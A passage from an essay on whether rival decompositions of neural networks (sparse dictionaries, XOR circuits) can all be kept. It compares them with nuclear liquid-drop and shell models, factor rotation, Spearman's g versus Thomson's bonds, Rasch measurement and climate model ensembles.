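On artificial data, the SAE with the smallest error was almost perfectly reproducible, but on Pythia-160M the one with the smallest error was the least reproducible. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which may fail to find the best solution. But one might also expect this result if Pythia's activation vectors aren't sparse combinations of vectors from any fixed dictionary. Different dictionaries could then have similarly small errors, and better training might not make the SAEs more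 reproducible.

They also argue that if a network has a true mechanism, two SAEs that suggest different mechanisms can't both be correct. That is right when the claim is that a dictionary identifies the only units in a particular step, but it doesn't follow for weaker claims, such as that a direction in the dictionary has a certain effect on the output.

### Several algorithms for one behaviour

Two algorithms are better candidates for a real contradiction than two dictionaries, because an algorithm specifies how parts work together to produce an output, while a dictionary only lists parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations that have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Requiring a shared purpose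 and simplification excludes harmless cases, such as one description of ion channels and another of neurons, which are at different levels.

They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. This function takes two inputs, a and b, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

Another is

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

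These are different algorithms, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same intermediate results in the first formula but opposite ones in the second.

Méloux and colleagues looked for an algorithm in two ways. They first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logic gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

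They also started from the algorithms, testing by hand two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. For each intermediate result in a formula, they looked for neurons that could represent it. They then replaced those neurons' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the formula. They found 159 ways of matching neurons to a formula that passed this test perfectly, including some for each formula.

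The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four functions. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the problem persists at that scale.

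The explanations are incompatible in their sense, but not necessarily in the strict sense. For example, a neuron whose activation is a + b outputs 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. Someone who counts both 1 and 2 as "on" will interpret the neuron as OR, and someone who counts only 2 as "on" will interpret it as AND. Both interpretations follow from the more precise statement that the neuron adds its inputs. Different circuits can also coexist, since a network may contain several parts that could each perform the whole task.

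The explanations conflict if each includes the claim that the network uses this algorithm and no other. But that claim of exclusivity isn't needed to derive the successful predictions, because the formula and its location in the network are enough to predict what happens when someone swaps activations there. Exclusivity is therefore not an essential posit, and most of the conflict disappears without it.

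Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions. The comparison overstates how closely the circuits are related. For ordinary mechanical systems, physicists can convert either formulation into the other by an exact rule, so both describe the same mechanics. No such rule exists for two circuits that merely produce the same outputs. If only one of them drives the intact network's behaviour, a stricter test could reveal which. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's components, including those it leaves out.

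## Comparing sparse dictionaries with nuclear models

Sparse dictionaries disagree with one another, but they are not strictly incompatible. According to the best current physics, the same is true of the liquid-drop and shell models, and physicists were still right to keep both. The argument from precedent therefore depends on its second premise, that a network's decompositions resemble the nuclear models in the ways that justify keeping both models.

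### Exact access to the network

Physicists needed simplified models because exact calculations are intractable for all but the few smallest nuclei (Kitouni, Nolte et al., *NuCLR*, 2023).

Neural networks don't present this obstacle. A computer can calculate GPT-2's output for any text. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can also record every weight, activation and gradient. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares these researchers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can measure and manipulate each atom. Such a physicist might not need rival models of the nucleus.

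But researchers know the parts exactly and still don't understand the whole. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of networks, since nothing about them is hidden. Running GPT-2 on a text only gives the output for that text. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts, too many to learn what the model does in general by trying them all. Physicists have a similar problem even when they can calculate from the underlying forces. Cao and colleagues could calculate how zirconium-80 rotates, but to learn what the rotation depended on, they had to close off an orbit and repeat the calculation.

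This reply justifies simplified descriptions of a network, but not necessarily more than one. Researchers have exact access to the network and can test any claim about an activation directly, which makes a lasting disagreement harder to excuse. Simon and colleagues hope for a single theory that covers training, internal representations and final weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer.

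Their criterion rules out an algorithm that reaches the right output by the wrong steps, but more than one decomposition can satisfy it. Both dictionaries for the four coloured shapes reproduce every activation vector exactly, so matching the activations isn't enough to choose between them.

### What each description is for

Physicists use the shell model to find the spin of oxygen-17 and the liquid drop model to explain why uranium releases energy when it splits. Researchers have no similar basis for choosing between two SAEs that differ only in their seeds, because both are trained for the same task and do it about equally well. One may have a latent for Supreme Court citations that the other lacks, but a researcher can discover this only by inspecting the latents. Anyone who needs the useful latents of both can put them in one larger dictionary without accepting any conflicting claims.

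The case for dictionaries of different sizes is better, because a researcher can say in advance what each is likely to be good for. A large dictionary may have a latent for a specific phrase such as "make sure", while a small one may have a single latent for a broad concept that someone wants to remove. The dictionaries are like maps at different scales. A road atlas of Europe omits most of the streets on a city map, but the two are consistent.

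Different types of dictionary have even more clearly separate uses. An SAE helps show what information a vector contains, while a transcoder helps show what an MLP does with it. But they describe different things, so they hardly compete.

The nuclear models are unusual because they have different strengths but describe the same object. Both models contribute to the predicted mass of a single nucleus. SAEs trained with different random seeds also describe the same vectors, but they don't have different strengths. Dictionaries of different sizes are the most similar to the nuclear models, although they differ mostly in their level of detail.

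### Success beyond the training data

Nuclear physicists didn't design the facts their models had to explain. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024), the mass formula's failures for light nuclei and at the magic numbers led to the shell model. That model then passed a further test by giving the correct spins of many nuclei.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activation vectors, and when researchers test it on new text, they check the same skill. This is like fitting the mass formula to half of the known nuclei and predicting the masses of the other half. Such a test can expose a dictionary that has only memorised its training data, but it is weak evidence that the latents are parts of the network's computation. SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values also did well on several common evaluations.

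Interventions provide stronger evidence. The standard SAE loss doesn't depend on what the network does with the vector afterwards. Suppose a latent seems to represent French, and increasing it makes the network write in French, while equally large changes in random directions don't. The dictionary has then succeeded at something it wasn't trained to do, much as the shell model did with spins.

However, two dictionaries can both succeed in this way. In the example of the coloured shapes, both can express the change that turns a red circle into a blue one. If the network then treats the circle as blue, the result supports both dictionaries equally. To justify keeping both, researchers would need some interventions whose effects only the first dictionary predicts correctly, and others whose effects only the second does.

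It can also be hard to infer what a part does from the effect of changing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a bird from singing properly, but a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream regions, which makes the silenced region look more important than it is. In language models, removing an attention head can make the head look less important than it is, because later parts of the network may partly compensate. The amount of compensation varies from one input to another.

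### States and motion

The nuclear models are in large part about change, such as how a drop vibrates and splits, or what happens when a nucleon moves from one orbit to another.

A dictionary mostly describes states. It lists the active latents for one vector but gives no rule for calculating the next layer's vector from them, so two such lists can't imply conflicting predictions about what the network will do next. In this respect, a dictionary resembles the mass formula, which gives the energy of a nucleus at rest. The nuclear models appear to conflict only when physicists describe how nucleons move.

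Researchers can supply the missing rules. A transcoder already describes a transformation, and researchers also build circuits out of latents, in which a latent in an early layer might increase another in a later layer. Two such circuits can predict different effects of removing the early latent, so circuits are closer to nuclear models than dictionaries alone are. But circuits needn't conflict either, as the tiny networks that compute XOR show.

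Simon and colleagues are most interested in another kind of change, training. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would describe how a network's parameters move during training, much as mechanics describes the motion of bodies. Dictionaries for a trained network don't describe this motion, but a successful theory of it might explain why only some directions appear in every dictionary.

### Parts and kinds

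Biology may be a better source of precedents than physics. Williams and colleagues use biology to explain feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Many researchers see feature splitting as a problem because they have no principled way to choose the right amount of detail. Williams and colleagues reply that it is a problem only if there is a single true decomposition.

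But in their biological examples, the lower level explains how something at the higher level works, as ion channels explain how a neuron fires. Feature splitting doesn't usually produce this relation. Suppose a small SAE has a latent for dogs, and a larger one has separate latents for poodles and terriers. The poodle latent doesn't explain how the network recognises dogs, because a poodle is a kind of dog, not a part of one. An explanation would more likely involve earlier layers, where the network might detect fur or a snout.

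Feature splitting is therefore more like dividing a genus into species than dividing a neuron into ion channels. Biologists use both genera and species, so this is still a precedent for keeping dictionaries of different sizes. But it isn't a precedent for keeping dictionaries of the same size from different seeds, because those aren't related as genus and species.

Williams and colleagues could rely instead on explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several cross-cutting models for different purposes. For example, an ecologist may group bats with swallows because both catch insects in flight, while a taxonomist groups them with whales because all are mammals. These classifications divide the same animals at the same level, as two dictionaries divide the same vectors. They also don't contradict each other, since a bat can be both a mammal and an insect hunter. Biology thus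 offers good precedents for using several decompositions, but these precedents work because the descriptions are compatible.

### Further tests

When the liquid-drop and shell models seemed to conflict, physicists looked for further evidence and a deeper explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends a similar approach to neural networks. It treats the existence of several decompositions as underdetermination, where the evidence so far doesn't show which of them, if any, describes the network's mechanism. It proposes six principles, numbered 0 to 5, and the right-hand column below applies each to two dictionaries for the same layer.

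| Principle | What to find out | Test for two dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How much the result depends on the method of measurement | Repeat the comparison with different scores and sparsity settings |
| 1 | What kind of part explains the behaviour | Check whether the behaviour depends on single latents or on a whole subspace |
| 2 | Whether the network uses the information | Remove the information and look for changes in later layers |
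| 3 | What operation the part performs | Intervene where the two dictionaries lead to different predictions |
| 4 | How the parts depend on each other | Disturb several parts separately and together |
| 5 | What stays the same under other conditions | Repeat the tests with other seeds, tasks and models |

The second principle matters because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers have found that models encode properties of language that their task doesn't require. A latent that accurately tracks such a property may not affect the output.

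The third principle offers the most direct way to choose between the dictionaries for coloured shapes. Suppose that a later part of the network responds to blue. It might read the amount of blue directly, as the separate dictionary suggests:

response = blue

Or it might detect the two combinations and add the results, as the combined dictionary suggests:

response = ReLU(blue + circle − 1) + ReLU(blue + square − 1)

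Both formulas give 1 for a blue circle or a blue square and 0 for the red shapes, so observing the network on these four inputs can't distinguish them. But a researcher can replace the activation vector with one that contains blue and no shape. The first formula then gives 1 and the second gives 0. Such a vector never occurs in normal use, so the researcher would still have to check that the intervention hasn't caused an unrelated disruption.

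The paper illustrates the fourth principle with an example from neuroscience. In mice, a region on each side of the brain becomes active before a planned movement. Each side might produce this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the activity was disturbed but soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest that each side can maintain the activity alone and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

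The fifth principle can lead researchers to give up the parts of the network they started with, because parts that seem natural at first may be details of one implementation. One of the paper's examples is the reproducible subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found behind unstable SAE directions. The paper also cites studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, although different components carried it out.

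These principles don't guarantee that a single description will turn out best. The paper allows that several levels of description may capture different parts of a mechanism. But that conclusion has to come from testing, and having several descriptions at the start is no reason to stop testing them. The proposal contains no new experiments on SAEs, and some of its tests could be laborious for dictionaries with tens of thousands of latents. Still, it makes better use of exact access to the network than an argument from the history of nuclear physics does.

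### Networks trained on nuclear data

Some networks predict properties of an atomic nucleus, such as its binding energy, from its number of protons Z and number of neutrons N. One can therefore compare the parts of these networks directly with the nuclear models.

The 2023 network of Kitouni and colleagues gives every value of Z and every value of N its own vector of 1,024 numbers. These vectors start out random, so the network initially has no information that 51 comes after 50. It learns to predict several properties at once, including separation energies, the energies needed to remove one proton or neutron. Kitouni and colleagues tested it by training 100 versions, each without 1% of the nuclei. They also withheld the neighbours' separation energies, because one could calculate the missing binding energies from them. The typical error was 0.13 MeV, compared with about 3 MeV for the drop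 formula.

They then examined the vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Unlike an SAE, PCA produces a basis. Early in training, the first two components separated even neutron numbers from odd ones, and the even numbers formed chains that broke at the magic numbers.

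This pattern depended partly on the design of the experiment, in which the network predicted only the difference between the measured binding energy and the drop formula's value. Building in physicists' knowledge of the drop model made the shell pattern clearer early in training, but the network ended up with similar accuracy and similar vectors without it.

In 2024, Kitouni and colleagues looked at the last hidden layer of a related network, trained on data for 3,363 nuclei. The output is a weighted sum of this layer's activations, so each principal component makes its own contribution to the prediction. They compared the components with terms that physicists use and found three close matches:

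- The largest component resembles the volume term.
- A smaller, rapidly alternating component resembles the pairing term.
- A component that looks like a staircase resembles a correction for magic numbers.

The correction for magic numbers is a combination of P and P², where

P = ν_Z ν_N / (ν_Z + ν_N)

and ν_Z and ν_N are the distances of Z and N from the nearest magic numbers.

The matches are striking because nobody gave the network these terms. But Kitouni and colleagues selected the matches by similarity from many possible pairs, and they acknowledge that the field has no quantitative measure of how interpretable such results are. They also used two components to derive a new formula for the binding energy. Its error was 4.6 MeV, compared with 8.0 MeV for the drop formula on the same data. The new formula includes the sine of a combination of N and Z, which has no counterpart in the drop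 formula.

### A double helix and a forgotten pattern

Richardson, Trifinopoulos and Williams (2025), in *The DNA of nuclear models*, simplified the network further and trained it only on binding energies. Plotted on their first three principal components, the network's proton and neutron vectors form two intertwined spirals. Position along the long axis of each spiral gives Z or N, so the network can add the two positions to obtain A = Z + N, which it needs for the volume term.

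The circular part helps with the asymmetry term, which depends on (N − Z)². If two points lie on a circle of radius one at the angles ωZ and ωN, the square of the distance between them is

2 − 2 cos(ω(N − Z)) ≈ ω²(N − Z)²

when the difference in angle is small. This distance stays the same if Z and N increase by equal amounts, so the network can reuse the same solution all along the spiral.

The spiral is a convenient but unnecessary way to represent the pattern in the masses. The training of these networks includes weight decay, a penalty for large parameters. When Kitouni and colleagues trained a network without it, the numbers still formed a continuous curve but no spiral, and the network was about as accurate.

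In the last hidden layer, Richardson and colleagues found that the largest component closely follows the whole drop formula. The first three components are nearly smooth functions of Z and N, like the drop terms. The others change abruptly from one number to the next, and most of them have approximately the form

F_Z(Z) + F_N(N)

The correction has one part that depends only on the number of protons and another that depends only on the number of neutrons. Researchers including Robert Jaffe had found the same pattern in 1969, but other physicists had largely forgotten it.

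The pattern suggests a way to improve mass predictions without a neural network. A neighbouring nucleus with the same Z has the same proton correction, and one with the same N has the same neutron correction. A diagonal neighbour differs in both Z and N, so it shares neither correction. Richardson and colleagues therefore used the errors for neighbouring nuclei to correct predictions. Using neighbours with the same Z or N improved the predictions considerably, but using diagonal neighbours didn't help.

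They report the following errors for 2,325 well-measured nuclei. WS4 is a conventional model that adds shell corrections to a modified drop formula.

| Method | Typical error (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Drop formula | 3.0 |
| Modified drop formula with F_Z, F_N and extra terms near doubly magic nuclei | 0.37 |
| WS4 | 0.28 |
| The modified drop formula above, corrected with neighbouring nuclei | 0.18 |
| The 2023 network | 0.13 |
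| WS4, corrected with neighbouring nuclei | below 0.12 |

This is good evidence that the pattern is a property of nuclei and not a quirk of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* requires independent evidence of this kind before researchers use a network's mechanism to draw conclusions about the outside world.

The internal parts of the networks are less stable than the pattern in the masses. The magic numbers stood out in the proton and neutron vectors of the earlier networks, but they don't in those of the 2025 network. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to the missing separation energies, for which shell structure matters more.

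The formulas for the shell correction also differ. Richardson and colleagues found a sum of a proton part and a neutron part, but P in the 2024 formula isn't such a sum. P is 5 if Z and N are both 10 away from a magic number, 1 if both are 2 away, and about 1.7 if one is 10 away and the other 2. If P were a sum of the two parts, the first two values would have the same total as the two mixed cases, but the totals are 6 and about 3.3. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the networks had different training data and the matches are only approximate. But a close match with a known formula doesn't show that no other formula would fit.

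### Splitting one prediction into branches

Instead of looking for drop and shell terms after training, one can build a network with separate places for them. Zai, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Physics-structured cooperative neural network for baseline-free nuclear mass modeling*, add the outputs of four branches:

- a smooth function of Z and N, intended for the overall trend
- two tables with one number for each Z and each N, intended for shell effects
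- a coarse grid over Z and N, intended for regional effects
- a small network that also receives whether Z and N are even or odd, intended for pairing

Zai and colleagues averaged the predictions of five such networks. The error was 0.269 MeV across all 3,558 nuclei in the data, most of which the networks had seen in training. For 688 randomly withheld nuclei it was 0.419 MeV, and for 122 newly measured nuclei it was 0.728 MeV. Ordinary networks with the same number of parameters had errors of 0.836 MeV across all nuclei and 1.232 MeV for the newly measured ones.

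The branches have recognisable roles, but the data don't fix how much each contributes. Training compares only their sum with the measured binding energy. If the proton table gains 0.1Z and the smooth branch loses 0.1Z, every prediction stays the same. This is similar to gauge freedom, and Zai and colleagues deal with it by looking at a quantity that such changes don't affect:

e(Z + 2) − 2e(Z) + e(Z − 2)

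where e(Z) is the entry for Z in the proton table. Adding any constant or any multiple of Z to the table leaves this quantity unchanged. A negative value means that a nucleus with Z protons has extra binding compared with its even or odd neighbours.

Zai and colleagues calculated this for seven major magic numbers in ten groups of five networks, with different seeds and settings. Of the 350 values, 348 were negative. The size of the effect varied much more. At Z = 50, for example, the group averages ranged from −3.51 to −1.88 MeV. The comparison with gauge freedom is imperfect because the branches can also exchange more complicated functions. For instance, some of the difference between even and odd numbers ended up in the tables instead of the branch designed for it. Zai and colleagues conclude that some features of the branches are stable but that the branches aren't a unique decomposition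 into physical terms.

The branches can still be useful. For nuclei with 35 protons, the network implausibly predicts that the energy needed to remove two neutrons falls from 2.23 to −0.51 MeV between 72 and 74 neutrons, then becomes positive again at higher neutron numbers. Zai and colleagues traced the fall to the smooth branch and the regional grid. The grid's contribution drops from 0.94 MeV to zero because there are no measured nuclei nearby.

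### Why adding the terms doesn't reconcile the models

A single prediction from these networks contains terms from both the drop and shell models, but this doesn't reconcile the models, because energies can be added whatever produces them. Strutinsky's method had already combined a drop energy with a shell correction decades earlier. It didn't explain how nucleons that attract each other so strongly can rarely collide, which physicists needed the exclusion principle to explain.

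A network that learns nuclear masses receives a few numbers for each nucleus, which don't include the mean free path or any other direct information about collisions. It can learn that lead-208 has extra binding without representing the orbits that explain why. Kitouni and colleagues write that their network has learned the shell model, but their evidence supports only the weaker claim that it has learned regularities in nuclear data that the shell model explains.

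The drop terms are no better as evidence that a network represents a fluid. The asymmetry term, which accounts for the circular part of the spiral, comes from the exclusion principle, not from any property of ordinary liquids. Kitouni and colleagues also trained a network on binding energies calculated from the drop formula, and its spiral was even clearer than that of the network trained on real measurements. It had learned the formula's arithmetic without any data from real nuclei.

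In each of these networks, the terms that resemble the drop model and those that resemble the shell model belong to the same decomposition, and the prediction needs both, so the networks also aren't examples of rival decompositions that researchers have to keep side by side. The disagreement between dictionaries corresponds to the different ways of dividing the sum of these terms. Zai and colleagues handle it by relying on the features that most of the divisions share.

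## Factor analysis and model ensembles as alternative precedents

For more than a century, psychologists have divided test scores into hidden parts and argued about which division is right. Their problem resembles that of sparse dictionaries more closely than anything in nuclear physics does. In factor analysis, they write a person's scores as combinations of a few unobserved factors, such as verbal or mathematical ability:

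x = μ + Λf + ε

Here x lists the person's scores, μ the average scores and f the person's factors. The matrix Λ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and ε is the part of each score that is specific to that test, including error. An SAE's reconstruction, W_dec z + b_dec, has the same form, with the dictionary W_dec in place of the loadings and the code z in place of the factors.

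For any invertible matrix T,

Λf = (ΛT)(T⁻¹f)

so one can change the factors and undo the change in the loadings, as with the queries and keys of an attention head. If T is a rotation, uncorrelated factors of equal variance stay uncorrelated. Other choices generally make them correlated, so psychologists who want uncorrelated factors allow only rotations.

Suppose that three tests depend on two uncorrelated factors and that all scores and factors have a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is then the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. The table gives three sets of loadings that differ only by a rotation.

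| Test | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, −0.57) |
| Arithmetic | (0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Word problems | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0) |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.04 | 2.60 | 2.97 |

In every set, vocabulary has a correlation of 0.40 with word problems and 0 with arithmetic, so we can't use the correlations to choose between sets B and C. But set B can be read as a verbal and a mathematical ability, while set C can be read as one ability that helps with all three tests and a second factor that separates people who are better at arithmetic from people who are better with words.

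### Simple structure

In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation with the fewest non-zero loadings, which he called simple structure. His rules, which Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, quote in full, require roughly that

- every test has a zero loading on at least one factor
- every factor has a zero loading for several tests
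- for any two factors, several tests depend on one but not the other
- for any two factors, many tests depend on neither (if there are at least four or five factors)
- for any two factors, few tests depend on both.

Thurstone was surprised that so plausible an idea met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians".

Computer programs now search for the rotation that scores best on some measure of simplicity. One measure is the sum of the absolute loadings, much as a standard SAE penalises the sum of the absolute values in its codes. Set B scores best on this measure. But a program that started from set A and accepted only small improvements would end at set C, because turning the axes slightly towards B raises the sum. Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) warn in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* that rotation programs often get stuck in this way, and that many software packages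 try only one starting point. They use algebra to find every solution that small changes can't improve, along with the other points where the score is locally flat, so that an analyst can compare them.

The result also depends on the choice of measure. If some rotation makes every test depend on a single factor, a family of common measures will select it. Fukasaku and colleagues prove that there is no such guarantee for a rotation that meets only Thurstone's weaker rules. In their simulations, they unexpectedly found that quartimax, an older measure, gave more interpretable loadings than varimax, the most widely used one.

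Rotating factors never changes how well they fit the data, whereas an SAE gives up some accuracy for sparsity. SAEs are therefore more like the regularised methods that *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) contrasts with rotation. Those methods estimate the loadings and make them sparse in one step. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) gives a reason to prefer them: because of sampling error, the estimated loadings are never exactly simple even if the true ones are, so rotation often leaves too many small non-zero values.

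Factor analysis and SAEs also differ in what is sparse. Thurstone wanted each test to depend on few factors, but didn't require each person to have only a few factors. An SAE uses few latents for each activation vector, but any latent can affect every coordinate of the vector.

### When the data favour one rotation

If simple structure only makes factors easier to read, sets B and C describe the same thing in different ways, and psychologists may use either. Statisticians long took this view. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin showed that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are normally distributed. If two such factors are independent and have equal variance, a plot of people's values on them is a round cloud, and no pair of axes stands out.

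Rohe and Zeng point out that, by a theorem that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell, the bell curve is the only distribution for which independent factors form a round cloud. With other distributions, the data can determine one set of axes, up to the order and signs of the factors. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax finds these axes, given enough data, if the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3. Any factor that is zero more than five sixths of the time meets the kurtosis condition. A feature that is present in one input out of a hundred, always at the same strength, has a kurtosis of 98.

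This theorem concerns the factors' values, not the loadings, so it is closer to what an SAE does. Rohe and Zeng illustrate it with 300,000 *New York Times* articles, described by the words they contain. Plotted on pairs of principal components, the articles form streaks that radiate from the centre, and varimax turns the axes to lie along the streaks. Thurstone had looked for such streaks by eye. When the points filled a circle instead, he thought a placement of the axes would be convincing only if it led to an interpretation that seemed right.

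Factor rotation would therefore justify treating different axes of one subspace as interchangeable only if the data don't favour any of them. One could apply Thurstone's check to the unstable SAE directions that lie in a reproducible subspace. Streaks would suggest that some directions are better than others, and a round cloud would suggest that the choice is arbitrary. The precedent doesn't cover dictionaries that span different subspaces or make different errors. Rohe and Zeng's theorem also requires at least as many measured variables as factors, so it doesn't settle whether an oversized dictionary is unique.

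### One general ability or many small ones

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests seem to have little in common. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, g, on which all the tests draw. If g is all that two tests share, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it:

r_ij = l_i l_j

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916, at first with dice, that such correlations can arise without a general factor. In his later model, the mind contains a large number N of small elements, or bonds, which could be anything from inherited traits to habits of thought. Each test draws on a random selection of them. If test i uses a fraction p_i of the bonds and test j a fraction p_j, they share N p_i p_j bonds on average, and the expected correlation is

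r_ij = N p_i p_j / √(N p_i × N p_j) = √(p_i p_j)

This is Spearman's formula with l_i = √p_i. For example, if there are 1,000 bonds, a test that uses 810 and a test that uses 640 share about 518, which gives a correlation of 0.72. Spearman's model gives the same correlation if the loadings are 0.9 and 0.8.

Spearman's test for g was whether the correlations among any four mental tests satisfy r₁₂r₃₄ = r₁₃r₂₄, as they should if there is a single general factor. But Thomson's model also predicts correlations that satisfy this equation. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary call the two models "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

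Most psychologists kept g and ignored Thomson's bonds, partly because his model was hard to understand, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, and that psychologists usually interpret it as a cause of the scores rather than a summary of them. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* says that most researchers accept g as a description of the correlations among test scores but still debate what it is.

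Several researchers have revived Thomson's idea since 2009. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, on this view, the correlations arise only because each test measures several things. They would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one thing, but that seems to be impossible.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, sides with Spearman and argues that Thomson only restated Spearman's theory. Tredoux reasons that every bond can help with every test, so the bonds amount to general ability cut into small pieces, and the fraction of them that a test uses plays the role of its loading. This is right about the expected correlations, but the two models could still predict different effects of interventions. An injury that reduced g would lower all scores in proportion to their loadings. An injury that destroyed certain bonds would lower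 only the scores on tests that used them, so scores on two tests with the same loading could fall by different amounts.

Thomson wrote in 1950 that the dispute would disappear if psychologists regarded factors as mere statistical coefficients, like an average or a cost-of-living index. Tredoux notes that Thomson dropped this concession a year later. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, an informal note, tentatively suggests a geometric way to tell a factor model from a bond model. A model with fewer factors than tests restricts the expected scores to a line, a plane or a similar subspace, whereas a model with more bonds than tests doesn't. Noise in the scores would make the difference hard to see.

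The models aren't strictly incompatible, because the successful predictions require only that correlations have the form of a product. They are still a good comparison for a dispute in which one researcher attributes a behaviour to a single latent and another attributes it to many latents with small, overlapping effects. Both researchers may use their descriptions to predict the behaviour, but a good fit doesn't justify either in claiming to have found the mechanism. Unlike Thomson, they can also remove the parts in different combinations and see what happens. The precedent supports keeping both accounts until someone does that experiment.

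### Rasch measurement and item response theory

Boge offers psychological measurement as a second example of strict incompatibility, alongside the atomic nucleus. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, proposed that the probability of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability β and the question's difficulty δ:

P = 1/(1 + e^(δ − β))

Item response theory also allows questions to differ in how sharply they separate able people from less able ones, which a further parameter α measures:

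P = 1/(1 + e^(α(δ − β)))

Some versions add another parameter for guessing.

Rasch insisted that a comparison between two questions must not depend on who answers them. If a person answers exactly one of two questions correctly, and the questions have difficulties of 0 and 1, Rasch's model gives a 73% probability that the correct answer was to the first question, whatever the person's ability. If α is instead 1 for the first question and 2 for the second, the probability is 88% for a person with an ability of 0 but only 27% for a person with an ability of 3. The second question is therefore harder than the first for the less able person but easier for the more able one. Item response theorists accept this as a fact about the questions, while Rasch's followers conclude that the questions don't measure a single ability.

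Both approaches have had successes. Rasch kept his model when a Danish military intelligence test didn't fit it. He examined the test instead and found that it mixed different kinds of questions. The military designed four new tests to avoid this problem, but these didn't fit either. Rasch discovered that people had run out of time, and once he separated unanswered questions from wrong answers, the model fitted. A more flexible model would probably have fitted the original data and left these faults hidden. Flexible models fit many kinds of data, though, and it isn't clear that Rasch's approach would work for all of them.

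Boge argues that Rasch's success depended on excluding parameters that item response theory needs for its own successes. Setting α to 1 for every question turns the item response formula into Rasch's, but he doesn't think this makes Rasch's theory a limiting case of item response theory, because the substitution doesn't recover the discovery of the faults. He concedes that predicting some fault or other is less impressive than predicting a specific one.

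The case for strict incompatibility is weak. Finding the faults required Rasch to treat a poor fit as a warning, but not to assume that α really is the same for every question. An item response theorist could also notice unusual values of α and look for the cause. The two sides disagree mainly about what counts as good measurement, and hence about whether to change the test or the model when the fit is poor.

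Interpretability researchers face a similar choice when a dictionary fits poorly. They can add latents, or they can keep the dictionary small and ask whether the network represents information the way an SAE assumes. Rasch's example supports having different groups pursue both policies, but it gives no reason to think that all the resulting dictionaries are correct.

### Ensembles of climate models

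The philosopher Wendy Parker discusses ensembles of climate models, which scientists run together even though the models contradict each other. Some ensembles run one model from different initial conditions, which corresponds to factual inconsistency. Others combine models with different structures, which corresponds to conceptual inconsistency. As Lisciandra and Korbmacher report, Parker holds that the aim is to find results that stay the same across the models, and so to reduce the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right structure, parameters or initial conditions. One such result is that more carbon dioxide makes the climate warmer.

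Scientists can use such agreement to estimate how probable a result is. Lisciandra and Korbmacher object that it doesn't explain why the result holds.

SAEs trained from different seeds resemble an ensemble of runs of one climate model from different initial conditions, and a mixture of standard, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs resembles an ensemble of different climate models. But the atmosphere has a real initial state, which climate scientists try to estimate, while no SAE seed is the correct one for a network. Varying the seed therefore shows how much a dictionary depends on chance in its training, rather than covering a range of possibilities for the network itself.

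### Trade models with one equation

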